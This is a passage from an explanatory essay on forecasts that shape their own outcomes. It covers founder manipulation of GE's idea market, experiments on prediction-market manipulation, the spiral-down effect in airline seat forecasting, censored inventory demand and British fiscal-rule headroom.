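Pushing up a price was also cheaper than it would have been if shares had paid out on an outside outcome, because the founder's own trades counted toward the closing average that set the payout. If other traders pay $80 for an idea during the last week and the founder accounts for half the volume at $96, the average is $88, and each share she holds pays $8 more than it would have without her trades. The founder of the third-placed idea accounted for 53% of its volume and still finished third among all traders, having bought many shares before a late rise in the price.

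Ideas whose founders traded heavily tended to finish with higher prices, and the correlation was strong (p < 0.001). But this doesn't prove that the founders caused the high prices. A founder may trade more because her idea is already popular, or because she has good reason to think it is the best. The idea that finished fourth reached $81 without any trades by its founder. Another founder accounted for 43% of the trading volume in an idea that finished 20th, at $40.

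However, the figures for founders leave out other people with a stake. Two ideas tied for first place at $98. The organizers had entered one of them themselves, so it had no founder, but they later discovered that two of its biggest traders had worked on the concept and stood to benefit from the funding. Supporters of the two ideas accused each other of improper trading during the contest, though the organizers found nothing serious. Prices were capped at $99, which left almost no room to show which idea was better, and GE funded both.

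GE was pleased with the market and decided to file patents on several other ideas. Sales and profits would take years to appear, so the organizers surveyed participants instead. Participants thought highly of the ideas but disagreed about whether the market had ranked them well. This is decent evidence that the market was a good way to collect ideas, but it gives very little reason to think the market picked the right ones to fund.

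### Remedies that GE considered

The organizers had seen founders behave like this in earlier markets, but never enough to affect the result. They listed nine possible remedies and found drawbacks in most. If GE banned founders from trading their own ideas, friends could trade for them, and employees might submit fewer ideas. If it capped the number of shares one person could own, a founder could keep buying and selling the same shares. Requiring smaller orders, or a gap of at least $10 between a trader's offers to buy and sell, would make propping up a price more tedious but wouldn't prevent it. Removing the reward would remove the motive, but GE ran the market to find and fund ideas.

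Another remedy was to bring back short selling, which lets traders bet against an idea without owning shares in it. GE had dropped it because traders in an earlier market found it confusing. Without it, traders who thought an idea was overpriced could sell the shares they owned, but then couldn't push the price any lower. Short selling would have helped little on its own while payouts depended on closing prices, because a trader who bet against an idea at $90 would lose money if its founder could hold the price at $95.

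Ottaviani suggested changing the payout. GE could tie it to a later measure of an idea's profitability, even a very rough one, or to a ranking by the review panel's experts, although traders might then try to guess the panel's opinion instead of judging the idea's merits. GE could also run two markets in the same ideas and pay traders in each according to the closing prices in the other, so that they couldn't raise the value of their own shares by overpaying for them. To measure the founders' influence, he proposed running a second market in which they couldn't trade their own ideas.

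The organizers doubted that restrictions would make the prices more accurate, because a founder presumably knows more about her idea than anyone else. Ottaviani mentions a simpler precaution in a market run by the software company Nosco. Managers there seriously consider the top ten ideas instead of automatically funding the first, so a founder gains much less by moving from second place to first.

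### Paying people to distort a price

GE never knew what its ideas were actually worth, so it couldn't measure how inaccurate its market's prices were. Experimenters in a laboratory can measure this because they choose the right answer themselves, and they can also pay some of the traders to hide it.

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a 2006 experiment and found that manipulators did little harm. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. An asset was worth one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders together had enough information to identify the value. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Because they had an obvious reason to push the price up, the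 other traders allowed for it, and prices were no less accurate.

A follow-up by Oprea and colleagues added observers who watched the trading and guessed the asset's value. Manipulators earned more if the observers guessed a particular target, but the observers guessed as accurately as before. In both experiments, however, manipulators bore the losses from their own bad trades, and each would have preferred that the others bear the cost of moving the price.

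Deck and his colleagues designed their experiment to favor the manipulator. Eight traders bought and sold a contract that paid 100 if a hidden color was black and nothing if it was white. Each trader had a private hint that was right two times in three. The hints were much more informative when pooled. If six of the eight pointed to black, the odds of black were 2⁶⁻², or 16 to 1, and a market that pooled the hints perfectly would have priced the contract at 94. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two colors under a proper scoring rule. In 16 of the 20 rounds, the experimenters added a manipulator who knew the true color, had plenty of cash, and earned money only from what the forecasters put on the wrong color.

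Manipulators did succeed in the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021). Prices were imperfect but improved the forecasts when there were no manipulators, and carried no information when there were. The forecasts of inexperienced forecasters then tended to point away from the truth. Only one session had manipulators, so the experiment shows that a determined manipulator can ruin a market but not how often one would.

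GE's founders were more like these manipulators than like those of 2006, because they didn't mind losing play money either. Unlike them, though, the founders had ordinary budgets, and many probably believed in their ideas. Deck and colleagues also found that manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, so the offers still waiting to be accepted remained informative. A company might therefore learn something from unfilled orders, but not in a market like GE's, where founders used those orders to hold up prices.

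### Traders with no stake in the decision

Conditional markets can give even a trader who doesn't care what the company decides a reason to manipulate prices. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) give the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers and wants the project finished on time. The market price for finishing on time is 60 cents if she hires A and 80 cents if she hires B. A trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%.

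The price of B is already right, so he can't expect to make money there. The price of A is 10 cents too low, but he will lose his profit there if the manager hires B and cancels the trades in A. So he buys A up toward 70 cents and sells B until its price falls below A's. The manager hires A, so his trades in A stand and the company cancels his misleading trades in B at no cost to him. She gets a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of the 80% she could have had with B.

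Teschner and his coauthors tested whether people manipulate prices to influence a decision. They recruited participants online and dropped nearly half of them for failing a test on the rules. The rest traded on two urns, each with 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black, and they knew the contents of both. A simulated manager wanted to draw a black ball. In one version she drew from the urn with the higher price, and in another she drew from both, which left traders no decision to influence.

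In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone against an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. Where manipulation could be profitable, the combined pricing error for the two urns was 33 points when the manager drew from both urns and about 39 when she followed the prices. Over all rounds, the wrong urn had the higher price 17.4% of the time when she drew from both and 21.8% when she followed the prices. Most of the mistakes therefore came from people who had no reason to mislead anyone.

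Theorists had suggested that the manager could deter manipulation by choosing partly at random, so that no trader could be sure his misleading trades would be cancelled. Traders distorted prices just as much when she did this, and the random choices raised her share of wrong decisions to 40.2%.

The second experiment put 186 people into pairs. A trader who pushed B's price down now risked real losses on contracts he had sold too cheaply if his partner pushed it back up. Teschner and colleagues report that manipulation disappeared. Their estimate of the extra error was slightly below zero, but its standard error was 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 6 points in the first one. A company can also learn little from it about traders like GE's founders, who wanted a particular decision and would have accepted a loss to get it.

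### Managers who stop trusting the price

A manipulator can do damage without moving the price if managers suspect tampering and ignore an accurate forecast. Choo and his coauthors designed an experiment around this possibility, with eight traders and four managers in each of 14 sessions. One of three states was true, and each state had its own contract and its own policy. The managers saw the prices, then voted for a policy or the status quo. Each manager earned 400 points for the right policy, lost 400 for a wrong one, and earned 100 for the status quo. Voting for a policy was therefore worthwhile only if its probability p of being right was above 62.5%, the point at which 400p − 400(1 − p) equals 100.

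As in the 2006 experiment, half the traders knew that one state was false, and the other half knew that a different state was false. Two traders in the same group were potential manipulators. In about half of the rounds, they each earned 1,000 points if the managers chose the policy for the state they knew to be false. In some sessions everyone knew whether the manipulators had this incentive, while in the others the managers and honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they did.

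| | Highest price on the true state | Votes for the right policy | Votes for the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knows it | 93% | 87.5% | 2.4% |
| No manipulators, but people suspect them | 95% | 71.4% | 13.1% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knows it | 75% | 53.1% | 10.7% |
| Manipulators, and people only suspect them | 68% | 46.9% | 20.5% |

The first two rows show the effect of suspicion alone. Prices pointed to the right answer as often as before, but votes for it fell by 16 percentage points. The evidence for that drop is suggestive (p = 0.065), and the evidence for a rise in votes for the status quo is slightly stronger (p = 0.045). Choo and colleagues estimate that the suspicious managers earned 63% of what they would have made by always voting for the policy with the highest price.

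When manipulators were active, they bid up the contract for the state they knew to be false. Honest traders in the other group then saw two expensive contracts and couldn't tell which state was true. But the manipulators rarely made the false state look most likely. The highest price was right 75% or 68% of the time, above the 62.5% that managers needed to match the status quo. Following it would have earned them roughly 200 or 140 points a round. Many managers voted against the market, so they earned less than the 100 points they would have got by always choosing the status quo.

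Looking at the gap between the prices would have helped them. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was on the true state in 25 of the 28 rounds with manipulators. A company could give its managers a similar rule, but it would first need records of past markets to learn how large a gap to trust.

Managers can also make poor decisions because people don't understand how a market is meant to work. In *Improving decisions with market information*, Dianat and Siemroth (2021) ran an experiment in which workers knew the state of a project and their manager needed to know it. They compared two market designs, and the one that was better in theory led to worse decisions. After the experimenters advised participants on how the market was supposed to work, decisions improved and the two designs did about equally well.

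### Random bets in 817 public markets

Attempts to manipulate public markets have mostly failed. During the 1999 state election in Berlin, a political party urged its supporters to buy its contracts in a prediction market, but the price rose only briefly. At American racetracks, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and then cancelled them, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But it is hard to tell from a historical case what the price would have been without interference, and betting on a horse race lasts only a short time.

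Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on a much larger scale. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a public site where users at the time bet with a currency they could only donate to charity. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, down by 5, or leave it alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

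The effects were still visible after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week. A second, similar experiment on markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi argue that the effects persisted partly because traders learn from prices. A trader who sees a price of 45% may take it as a sign that other people know something and revise her own estimate toward it. They also suspect that the changes lasted because they were small, since a jump from 40% to 45% still looks plausible, while a jump to 90% would attract attention.

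The effects of the random bets on Manifold faded more in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those where another site offered a market on the same question. Most company markets have few traders, little activity and no outside market on the same question. At GE, between 30 and 72 people traded each idea, and no outside site publishes a price for the date on which a company will finish its ordering system. A project's sponsor can also keep buying to defend the new price, which nobody was doing in the Manifold experiment.

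### Whether manipulators attract informed traders

Some economists think manipulators can make a market more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue this with a mathematical model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In the model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. They do know the average target and allow for it, so it has no effect on the price. The manipulator can still push the price up or down unpredictably. This misprices contracts, which gives people a reason to find out what the contracts are really worth, because anyone who knows can profit.

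In the ordering system example, an engineer could learn the system's true chance of success by spending an afternoon reading the code, but she would want at least $20 to do it. She can trade 100 contracts. If she expects the price to be wrong by 10 cents, she would make only $10, so she doesn't look. If she thinks someone is manipulating the price and expects it to be wrong by 30 cents, she would make $30, so she reads the code. When enough people do the same, the price can end up closer to the true chance of success than if nobody had tried to manipulate it.

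The argument depends on the engineer getting paid for being right, and GE's traders weren't. A GE employee who investigated an overpriced idea and found it worthless would have profited only if its price fell before the market closed, and the person who proposed the idea was working to keep the price up. Even when a real event settles the contracts, the possible winnings have to justify an afternoon of investigation. Prizes as small as Google's may not, while a sponsor may be trying to win a budget or a promotion. If both trade with play money, the engineer has little reason to bet against a sponsor who is willing to lose hers.

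A trader who wants to correct a manipulated price needs enough money to move it back and permission to bet against the project. Deck and his colleagues gave their manipulators ample cash, and GE's traders could sell only shares they owned. In a public market, a large mispricing attracts professional traders from outside. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that these traders may be unable to enter a company's internal market, which leaves the correction to employees who have the time and play money.

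Some of those employees must be able to learn the truth without having a stake in the decision. Some of Google's programmers met this condition. For a new product concept or a secret acquisition, nearly everyone who knows anything about it may be on the team that wants it approved. Informed employees outside the team also need anonymity, since few people will bet openly against their boss's project.

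Finally, other traders have to correct a manipulated price before the committee decides. Hanson and Oprea's result concerns the average accuracy of prices, but a committee usually looks at a price once. The sponsor only has to hold the price above the committee's cutoff on the day of the meeting, even if it collapses a week later. GE's organizers anticipated this kind of timing and didn't announce when their market would close. A funding committee could also protect itself by using the average price over several weeks, or the price on a day it picks at random afterward.

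## Airline seat forecasts that confirm themselves

A forecast can mislead a company even when nobody tries to distort it. Airlines sell seats on the same flight at several prices, and discount customers tend to book early. If an airline sold cheap tickets to everyone who asked, it would have no seats left for the business travelers who book in the last week and pay much more. It therefore forecasts how many full-fare tickets it could sell, holds back about that many seats from discount sale, and uses the resulting sales to forecast demand for the next flight.

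### Littlewood's rule

In 1972 Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC worked out how many seats to withhold. Suppose the full fare is $500 and the discount fare is $200. Selling a seat at the discount brings in $200 for certain. Withholding it brings in $500, but only if enough full-fare customers turn up to fill it. The airline should therefore keep withholding seats as long as the chance of selling the next one at full fare is above 200/500, or 40%. If D is the number of full-fare customers, f₁ the full fare and f₂ the discount fare, the number of seats to withhold, y, satisfies

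P(D > y) = f₂/f₁

For example, if the number of full-fare customers, D, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, the airline should withhold 60 seats, because the chance that D is more than 60 is 40%.

The rule gives the best answer if discount customers all book first and each customer wants only one kind of ticket. The second assumption is often badly wrong, because most people who would pay $500 would rather pay $200. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) studied 470 routes of a large US airline and found that 91% of customers bought the cheapest fare available.

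### A hundred seats and 120 customers

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzes what happens when an airline's forecasts ignore the effect of cheap tickets on full-fare sales. In the spiral-down effect, cheap tickets reduce full-fare sales, which lowers the next forecast of full-fare demand, so the airline holds back fewer seats for full-fare customers and sells even more cheap tickets.

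Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 120 customers, who arrive in random order. Half of them would pay $500, but all of them will take a $200 ticket if one is available. If the airline withholds y seats from discount sale, the first 100 − y customers buy discount tickets. That leaves 20 + y customers, so the airline sells (20 + y)/2 full-fare tickets on average. It uses that number as its next forecast and withholds that many seats.

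| Flight | Forecast and seats withheld | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 40 | $28,000 |
| Second | 40 | 60 | 30 | $27,000 |
| Third | 30 | 70 | 25 | $26,500 |
| Fourth | 25 | 75 | 22.5 | $26,250 |
| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 20 | $26,000 |

The first forecast, 60, is the true number of customers who would pay $500. But 20 of them arrive early enough to get a discount ticket, so the airline sells only 40 full-fare tickets and concludes that its forecast was too high. The forecast stops falling at 20, because the airline then sells as many full-fare tickets as it expects.

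An airline that judged its forecasters by accuracy would think they had improved with every flight, because their error shrinks from 20 tickets to zero. The planes are also fuller, with 100 passengers instead of 80, but revenue has fallen by $2,000 per flight. Even the first forecast led the airline to withhold too few seats. Each extra withheld seat costs $200 in discount sales and brings in an average of $250, half the $500 full fare. The airline would earn the most, $30,000 per flight, by offering no discounts, selling 60 tickets and leaving 40 seats empty.

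Under Littlewood's rule, the airline would withhold slightly more seats than the average forecast at these fares, but this makes little difference. If the airline always added one seat to its forecast, it would end up withholding 22 seats instead of 20.

### What the 2006 model proves

Cooper and his coauthors model a flight that departs repeatedly and has two fares. The airline uses Littlewood's rule to decide how many seats to withhold for full-fare passengers, and its forecasting method would settle on the right answer if full-fare demand didn't depend on how many seats it withheld. Cooper and his coauthors then derive conditions under which the number of withheld seats falls.

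Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, works through their results. In the simplest case, a fixed number of customers would all pay full fare but prefer the discount. If there are fewer customers than seats, the number of seats withheld from discount sale eventually falls to zero and everyone flies at the discount. If there are more customers than seats, the number withheld rises until every passenger pays full fare. If there are as many customers as seats, the number withheld stays where it started. The airline in this case counts every customer, including those it turns away, so missing data can't be the cause.

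The decline can be slow if the airline forecasts from its whole history instead of just the last flight. Eijken gives an example with 60 seats, 50 customers, and fares of 400 and 100. The airline starts by reserving all 60 seats for the higher fare, which is the best policy, and earns 20,000 per flight. By the 257th flight, which would come in under nine months if it flew daily, it earns 5,000.

When demand is random, the results need stronger assumptions. One version assumes that full-fare sales equal the number of withheld seats on average. The number of withheld seats then falls if the discount fare is more than half the full fare when sales follow a normal distribution, or more than about 37% of it when they follow an exponential distribution. With fares of $200 and $500, the ratio is 40%, so the number rises under the normal distribution and falls under the exponential one. The theorems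 therefore show that collecting more data won't necessarily correct a wrong model of customers and can make the decisions based on it worse, but they don't show that every airline using Littlewood's rule will lose money this way.

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier paper with the same title, simulated a more realistic flight with 100 seats and an average of 150 customers. The customers were split equally among those who would buy only discount tickets, only full-fare tickets, or either kind. The discount fare was 70% of the full fare. The best policy was to withhold 95 seats from discount sale. If the airline used its wrong model once, it would withhold 70, which wasn't disastrous. But when it kept updating its forecast from sales, the number fell toward zero over about 2,000 flights in all ten runs shown. At zero, the airline sells every seat at the discount and earns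 roughly a quarter less than it would under the best policy.

### Airline analysts who inflate their forecasts

The problem became more pressing in the early 2000s, when low-cost airlines dropped many of the restrictions, such as a required Saturday-night stay, that had kept business travelers from buying cheap tickets. Established airlines followed. In *Airline Revenue Management*, a 2008 lecture at MIT, Belobaba reported simulations in which an airline with a traditional forecasting system lost up to 45% of its revenue after removing restrictions. The spiral caused only part of that loss, because business travelers would have bought more cheap tickets even if the forecasts had never changed. Belobaba also said that without adjustment, these systems produced fuller planes but less revenue per passenger-mile, as in the example of the 100 seats.

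Staff at real airlines can notice when something is wrong. At the airline that Hortaçsu and his colleagues studied, analysts thought the pricing system set fares too low, so they raised the demand forecasts they fed into it. Across nearly 300,000 flights, forecasts were 15% above actual demand on average, with the gap falling from almost 25% early in the booking period to 8% near departure. The economists found that the airline wouldn't have gained if the analysts alone had changed how much they inflated the forecasts.

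This is some of the best evidence that an accurate forecast can be worse for a company than an inaccurate one. In the example, an analyst who kept forecasting 60 full-fare sales would be wrong by 20 tickets on every flight, but would earn the airline $2,000 more per flight than a colleague who correctly forecast 20. However, the study doesn't measure the spiral, and the airline's system had other flaws that lowered fares, such as ignoring that customers can switch between flights. Inflating the forecasts was also a crude fix. According to its own demand models, the airline still priced 38% of flights so low that a higher fare would have raised revenue.

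### Modeling what customers would choose

A more direct remedy is to forecast what customers would buy under each set of available fares. In the example, if the airline knew that half of its remaining customers would pay $500, it would value withholding another seat at $250 and stop offering discounts.

Belobaba describes two methods of this kind. Hybrid forecasting separates customers who want a particular kind of ticket from those who buy whatever is cheapest. Fare adjustment reduces the value the system assigns to a cheap ticket, to allow for the risk that the buyer would have paid more. In one of his examples, the system treats a $90 ticket as worth only about $22 and stops selling it. He estimates that such improvements, together with managing seats across the whole network, raise revenue by 3–4%. Reyes's 2006 MIT thesis, *Hybrid forecasting for airline revenue management in semi-restricted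 fare structures*, reports a revenue gain of about 3% from hybrid forecasting in simulations. Even with further improvements, the gain didn't make up for the revenue lost by easing fare restrictions.

Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010), in *Choice-Based Revenue Management*, fitted a model of customer choice to a major US airline's bookings between New York and Florida. In simulations based on the model, revenue rose by an average of 1.4% to 5.3%, depending on the market, although some of the smaller gains could have been due to chance. Even 1% is a lot of money for a large airline. However, these models need a lot of data, and the airline's records showed who had bought a ticket but not who had looked without buying. Its data on competitors' fares were so incomplete that the researchers did not use them.

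The spiral also deprives the airline of some of the data it needs to escape. Belobaba points out that an airline sees bookings at a higher fare only when it has closed the cheaper one. In the example, the number of customers who find only $500 tickets falls from 80 to 40 when the airline withholds 20 seats instead of 60.

### Estimating how many customers the airline turned away

Airlines also try to correct their sales records for customers they turned away. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) notes that bookings can understate demand when an airline closes a fare or runs out of seats, and cites methods for recovering the missing demand. These corrections help if the forecast has fallen very low. Suppose the airline in the example withholds only 10 seats. It sells 90 discount tickets, and 15 of the remaining 30 customers would pay $500, but only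 10 seats are left. The airline earns only $23,000, yet its forecast of 10 seems correct if it looks only at sales. Ignoring chance variation, every forecast from 0 to 20 confirms itself this way.

If the airline counts the five people it turned away, it raises its forecast to 15, then to 17.5, and gradually back to 20. The forecast never goes above 20, because at that point the airline isn't turning away anyone who would pay full fare. Of the 60 customers who would pay $500, 20 have paid it and the other 40 are on the plane with $200 tickets. Estimating unmet demand is worth doing, but it can't correct for customers who paid less than they were willing to.

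### What price experiments cost

An airline could find those 40 customers by offering no discounts on a few flights. In the example, each test flight would earn $30,000 instead of $26,000, but the airline doesn't know this beforehand. If only 30% of customers would pay $500, a test flight would earn $18,000. Under the usual forecasting routine, revenue would settle at about $22,600 per flight, so the airline would lose about $4,600 on each test flight.

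*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this trade-off to Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can get stuck at a bad one forever. The survey estimates that when customers' willingness to pay is stable, a good method of learning by experiment loses roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue over 10,000 customers. This 1% loss is smaller than most of the simulated gains from better forecasting. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (2026) proposes first charging a planned set of test prices, for a period that grows with the square root of the selling season's length. A season four times as long would need about twice as much testing.

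Experiments may not be enough if the seller fits the wrong model to the results. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), competing firms first set prices at random, then repeatedly estimate demand and charge whatever price looks most profitable. Because their demand model is wrong, they can end up charging more than they would under normal competition. The kind of feedback that loses the airline money can therefore raise prices for customers instead.

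Some sellers try to use existing records to estimate what customers would have done at other prices. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes an airline that tested this approach for several months on the prices of optional extras. The approach is cheaper than experimenting, but it only works if prices in the records vary enough to learn from.

### Factories that sell everything they make

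Manufacturers face a simpler version of the problem, because they can't sell what they haven't made. Suppose a factory forecasts demand for 1,000 pumps a month, makes 1,000, and sells them all. Its forecast looks perfect, whether customers wanted 1,000 pumps or 3,000. If it had forecast too many, the unsold pumps would have made the error obvious. A planner whose bonus depends on forecast accuracy therefore has a reason to aim low. An internal prediction market on sales, like Ford's, has the same weakness if its contracts pay out on units sold.

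*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves that if sales never exceed a fixed cap, no method can guarantee a good stock level, however much sales data it uses. Suppose each unsold pump costs the factory $10, each missed sale costs it $30, and demand could be as high as 3,000 pumps. Then for any rule the factory uses, some pattern of demand would make its expected costs at least $10,000 a month higher than with the best stock level.

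Ignoring lost sales can also make stock levels fall over time. In simulations in *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), a standard forecasting method treated sales as demand. It therefore lowered the stock level whenever the product ran out, which made the product run out more often. The paper calls this unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct the forecast, much as the airline's analysts did. A company that automates its ordering may lose that safeguard.

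Companies can get better data on demand by sometimes stocking more than they expect to sell. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) studies how to balance what a larger order reveals about demand against the risk of unsold goods. But *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) observes that many retailers set stock levels from past sales and then keep them fairly stable, without trying to learn more about demand. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) examines which past records are good enough for these retailers to use, since records show demand only within the range that stock levels covered.

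If the records aren't good enough, a company can choose the stock level that minimizes its worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) develops this approach for companies whose stock has repeatedly run out. The pump factory would make 2,500 pumps. It would lose $15,000 on 1,500 unsold pumps if demand were 1,000, and $15,000 on 500 missed sales if demand were 3,000. The answer depends heavily on the assumed maximum of 3,000, which the factory can't learn from its sales records. An easier first step is to record the date the pumps run out. If 1,000 pumps sell at a steady rate and are gone after 20 days of a 30-day month, demand was probably closer to 1,500.

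## British budget forecasts and the fiscal rules

Britain's borrowing rules apply to forecasts rather than results. Each autumn the chancellor of the exchequer, the minister who sets the budget, meets or breaks them depending on how the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects the public finances to look several years ahead. The OBR is an independent public body that began work in 2010, and a committee of three is responsible for its forecasts.

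The main rule concerns the current budget, which is revenue minus day-to-day spending. The UK government's *Autumn Budget 2024* (2024) states the aim as ensuring that "day-to-day spending is met by revenues". The chancellor meets the rule if the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts a balance or surplus in the financial year 2029–30. Borrowing to invest doesn't count towards this rule, but a second rule requires a broad measure of government debt to be falling as a share of the economy by the same year.

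The forecast surplus in 2029–30 is the chancellor's margin, which newspapers usually call headroom. It is roughly the amount that the chancellor could add to annual spending, or cut from taxes, and still meet the rule. With a margin of £10 billion, a permanent tax cut costing £12 billion a year would break the rule unless the Treasury raised or saved another £2 billion. A tax cut or spending increase that ended in 2028 would barely affect the margin, because the rule covers only the target year.

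The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and the Treasury exchange forecasts and policies for about two months before a budget. The OBR's first forecast, called "pre-measures", assumes existing policies. The chancellor reads it and proposes tax and spending measures. The OBR estimates their effects and returns a new forecast, and the chancellor can adjust the measures again before the final version. The pre-measures forecast is often self-defeating, because a forecast deficit leads the chancellor to raise taxes or cut spending. The published forecast already includes those measures, so it can still be right after the chancellor has reacted.

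### The £14 billion gap of March 2025

Rachel Reeves presented her first budget as chancellor in October 2024. Speaking as the OBR's chair, Hughes (2024) said it contained one of the largest increases in spending, tax and borrowing of any single budget in history. The budget left a margin of £9.9 billion.

Five months later the margin had gone. The March edition of the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) shows that existing policies would have produced a deficit of £4.1 billion in 2029–30. Most of the change came from higher interest rates and inflation, which added £10.1 billion to the expected cost of government debt. Reeves announced measures that restored the margin to exactly £9.9 billion.

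| | Effect on the 2029–30 margin |
|---|---|
| Margin in October 2024 | £9.9 billion |
| Worse outlook before new measures | −£14.0 billion |
| Welfare cuts | +£4.8 billion |
| Lower day-to-day spending by departments | +£3.6 billion |
| Tax and fee changes | +£2.2 billion |
| Indirect effects, mainly of planning reform | +£3.4 billion |
| Margin in March 2025 | £9.9 billion |

The welfare cuts would have reduced a disability benefit for about 800,000 claimants and made health-related payments less generous for 3 million families. The OBR calculated that the government's original plan would save less than ministers had expected. City AM's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) reports that Reeves responded with a further £500 million of benefit cuts at the last minute.

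Departments' day-to-day spending went up at first, by £1.7 billion in 2026–27, and fell only in the last two years of the forecast, which included the target year. The £3.4 billion came mostly from the OBR's estimate that easier planning rules would lead to more houses and a larger economy. If the OBR's estimate of a policy's effects can count toward the target, ministers have an extra reason to choose policies that it rates highly.

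A margin of £9.9 billion is small compared with the OBR's usual errors. Over its previous ten forecasts, its estimate of borrowing in the final year had changed by an average of £19.4 billion each time, before counting new policies. The last-minute benefit cuts were about a fortieth of that average change. Interest rates 0.6 percentage points higher would have eliminated the whole margin, and ten-year government bond yields had varied by a full percentage point since October.

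The OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at 54%. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve, that implies a chance of about 48% before Reeves's £14 billion of measures. The measures therefore raised the chance of a surplus by about six percentage points, but they changed the official verdict from a fail to a pass.

### The November 2025 budget

The government abandoned the disability cuts that summer. The OBR's November 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook* estimated that reversing them and an earlier cut to pensioners' winter fuel payments would cost £7 billion in 2029–30. The measures had let Reeves meet her fiscal rules in March, but the government will lose much of the expected savings. The OBR had warned in March that past welfare reforms often saved much less than expected.

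The OBR also lowered its forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. That alone could have reduced revenue by about £16 billion, but higher wages and inflation more than offset this. Spending rose faster still, so the margin before new measures fell to about £4 billion.

Reeves could have kept the existing margin and still met the fiscal rule. Instead she raised taxes by £26 billion, which paid for the welfare reversals and other spending and lifted the margin to £22 billion. A forecast shortfall therefore can't explain all her decisions. In its case for the budget, the UK government said the larger margin would give businesses and households more stability and certainty.

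Even £22 billion was about as large as the average change between one forecast and the next. It was two-fifths of £54 billion, the median gap between the OBR's forecast for borrowing and what the government borrows four years later. That gap comes partly from forecasting errors and partly from the tax cuts and spending that governments chose in response to shocks. Like Google's market on its own goals, the OBR is forecasting something that its readers can change.

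### One assessment a year

Until 2026 the OBR assessed compliance with the fiscal rules twice a year, so a bad spring forecast could force unplanned cuts, as in March 2025. The government changed the law to require only one assessment a year, at the budget. The March edition of the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) contains a full five-year forecast but doesn't assess compliance with the rules. The next assessment was in the October 2026 edition, published with the budget.

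| | March 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at the previous assessment | £9.9 billion | £9.9 billion | £21.7 billion |
| Margin before new measures | −£4.1 billion | About £4 billion | £12.5 billion |
| Margin after new measures | £9.9 billion | £21.7 billion | £14.5 billion |
| Chance of meeting the rule | 54% | 59% | 56% |
| Average change between forecasts | £19.4 billion | £21 billion | £18 billion |

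The events of 2026 give some support to the change. Between November and March, higher share prices and lower interest rates improved the outlook for 2029–30 by £8 billion. By October, higher borrowing costs and inflation had worsened it by £11 billion. A spring assessment might have tempted the chancellor to spend the temporary gain. The new system didn't entirely prevent this, however, because policies ministers announced before the March forecast still used up £6 billion.

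The Treasury also asked for just one pre-measures forecast before the October budget, instead of the several drafts it used to receive. This gave ministers fewer chances to react to changes that the next draft might reverse.

John Healey, the new chancellor in Andy Burnham's government, presented his first budget in October (Institute for Government, *Budget 2026*, 2026). His margin had shrunk by £9.2 billion before he made any decisions, and he restored only £2 billion of it. In March 2025 Reeves had restored all of the £14 billion she lost. This may be because Reeves's margin had fallen below zero and Healey's hadn't, but two budgets by different chancellors are too little evidence to tell. *The icebergs ahead* (Freedman, 2026) gives a political explanation, which is that Healey wanted a quiet budget without unpopular tax rises, even though this meant putting off hard decisions until next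 year.

The timing of an assessment matters. The government also has a cap on certain welfare spending in 2029–30, which it was on course to exceed by £2.8 billion after Healey's budget. But the OBR won't formally assess the cap until the first budget of the next parliament, and Healey left the overshoot in place.

The main rule also has a loophole. Now that 2029–30 is the third year of the forecast, the target year will move forward with each new forecast, so the chancellor will always be aiming for a surplus about three years away. In October 2024 and March 2025, the OBR expected the current budget to reach surplus in 2027–28. By November 2025 it expected this in 2028–29, and by October 2026 in 2029–30. The chancellor met the rule each time, even though the expected date of the surplus slipped by two years.

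### The fuel duty rise that governments keep cancelling

By law, the OBR's forecasts must reflect only current government policy, so they assume that fuel duty will rise every year with inflation and that a "temporary" cut of 5 pence a litre, made in 2022, will soon end. But chancellors have repeatedly frozen the duty since 2010. The OBR puts the cost of the freezes and the 5 pence cut, up to 2027–28, at £139 billion.

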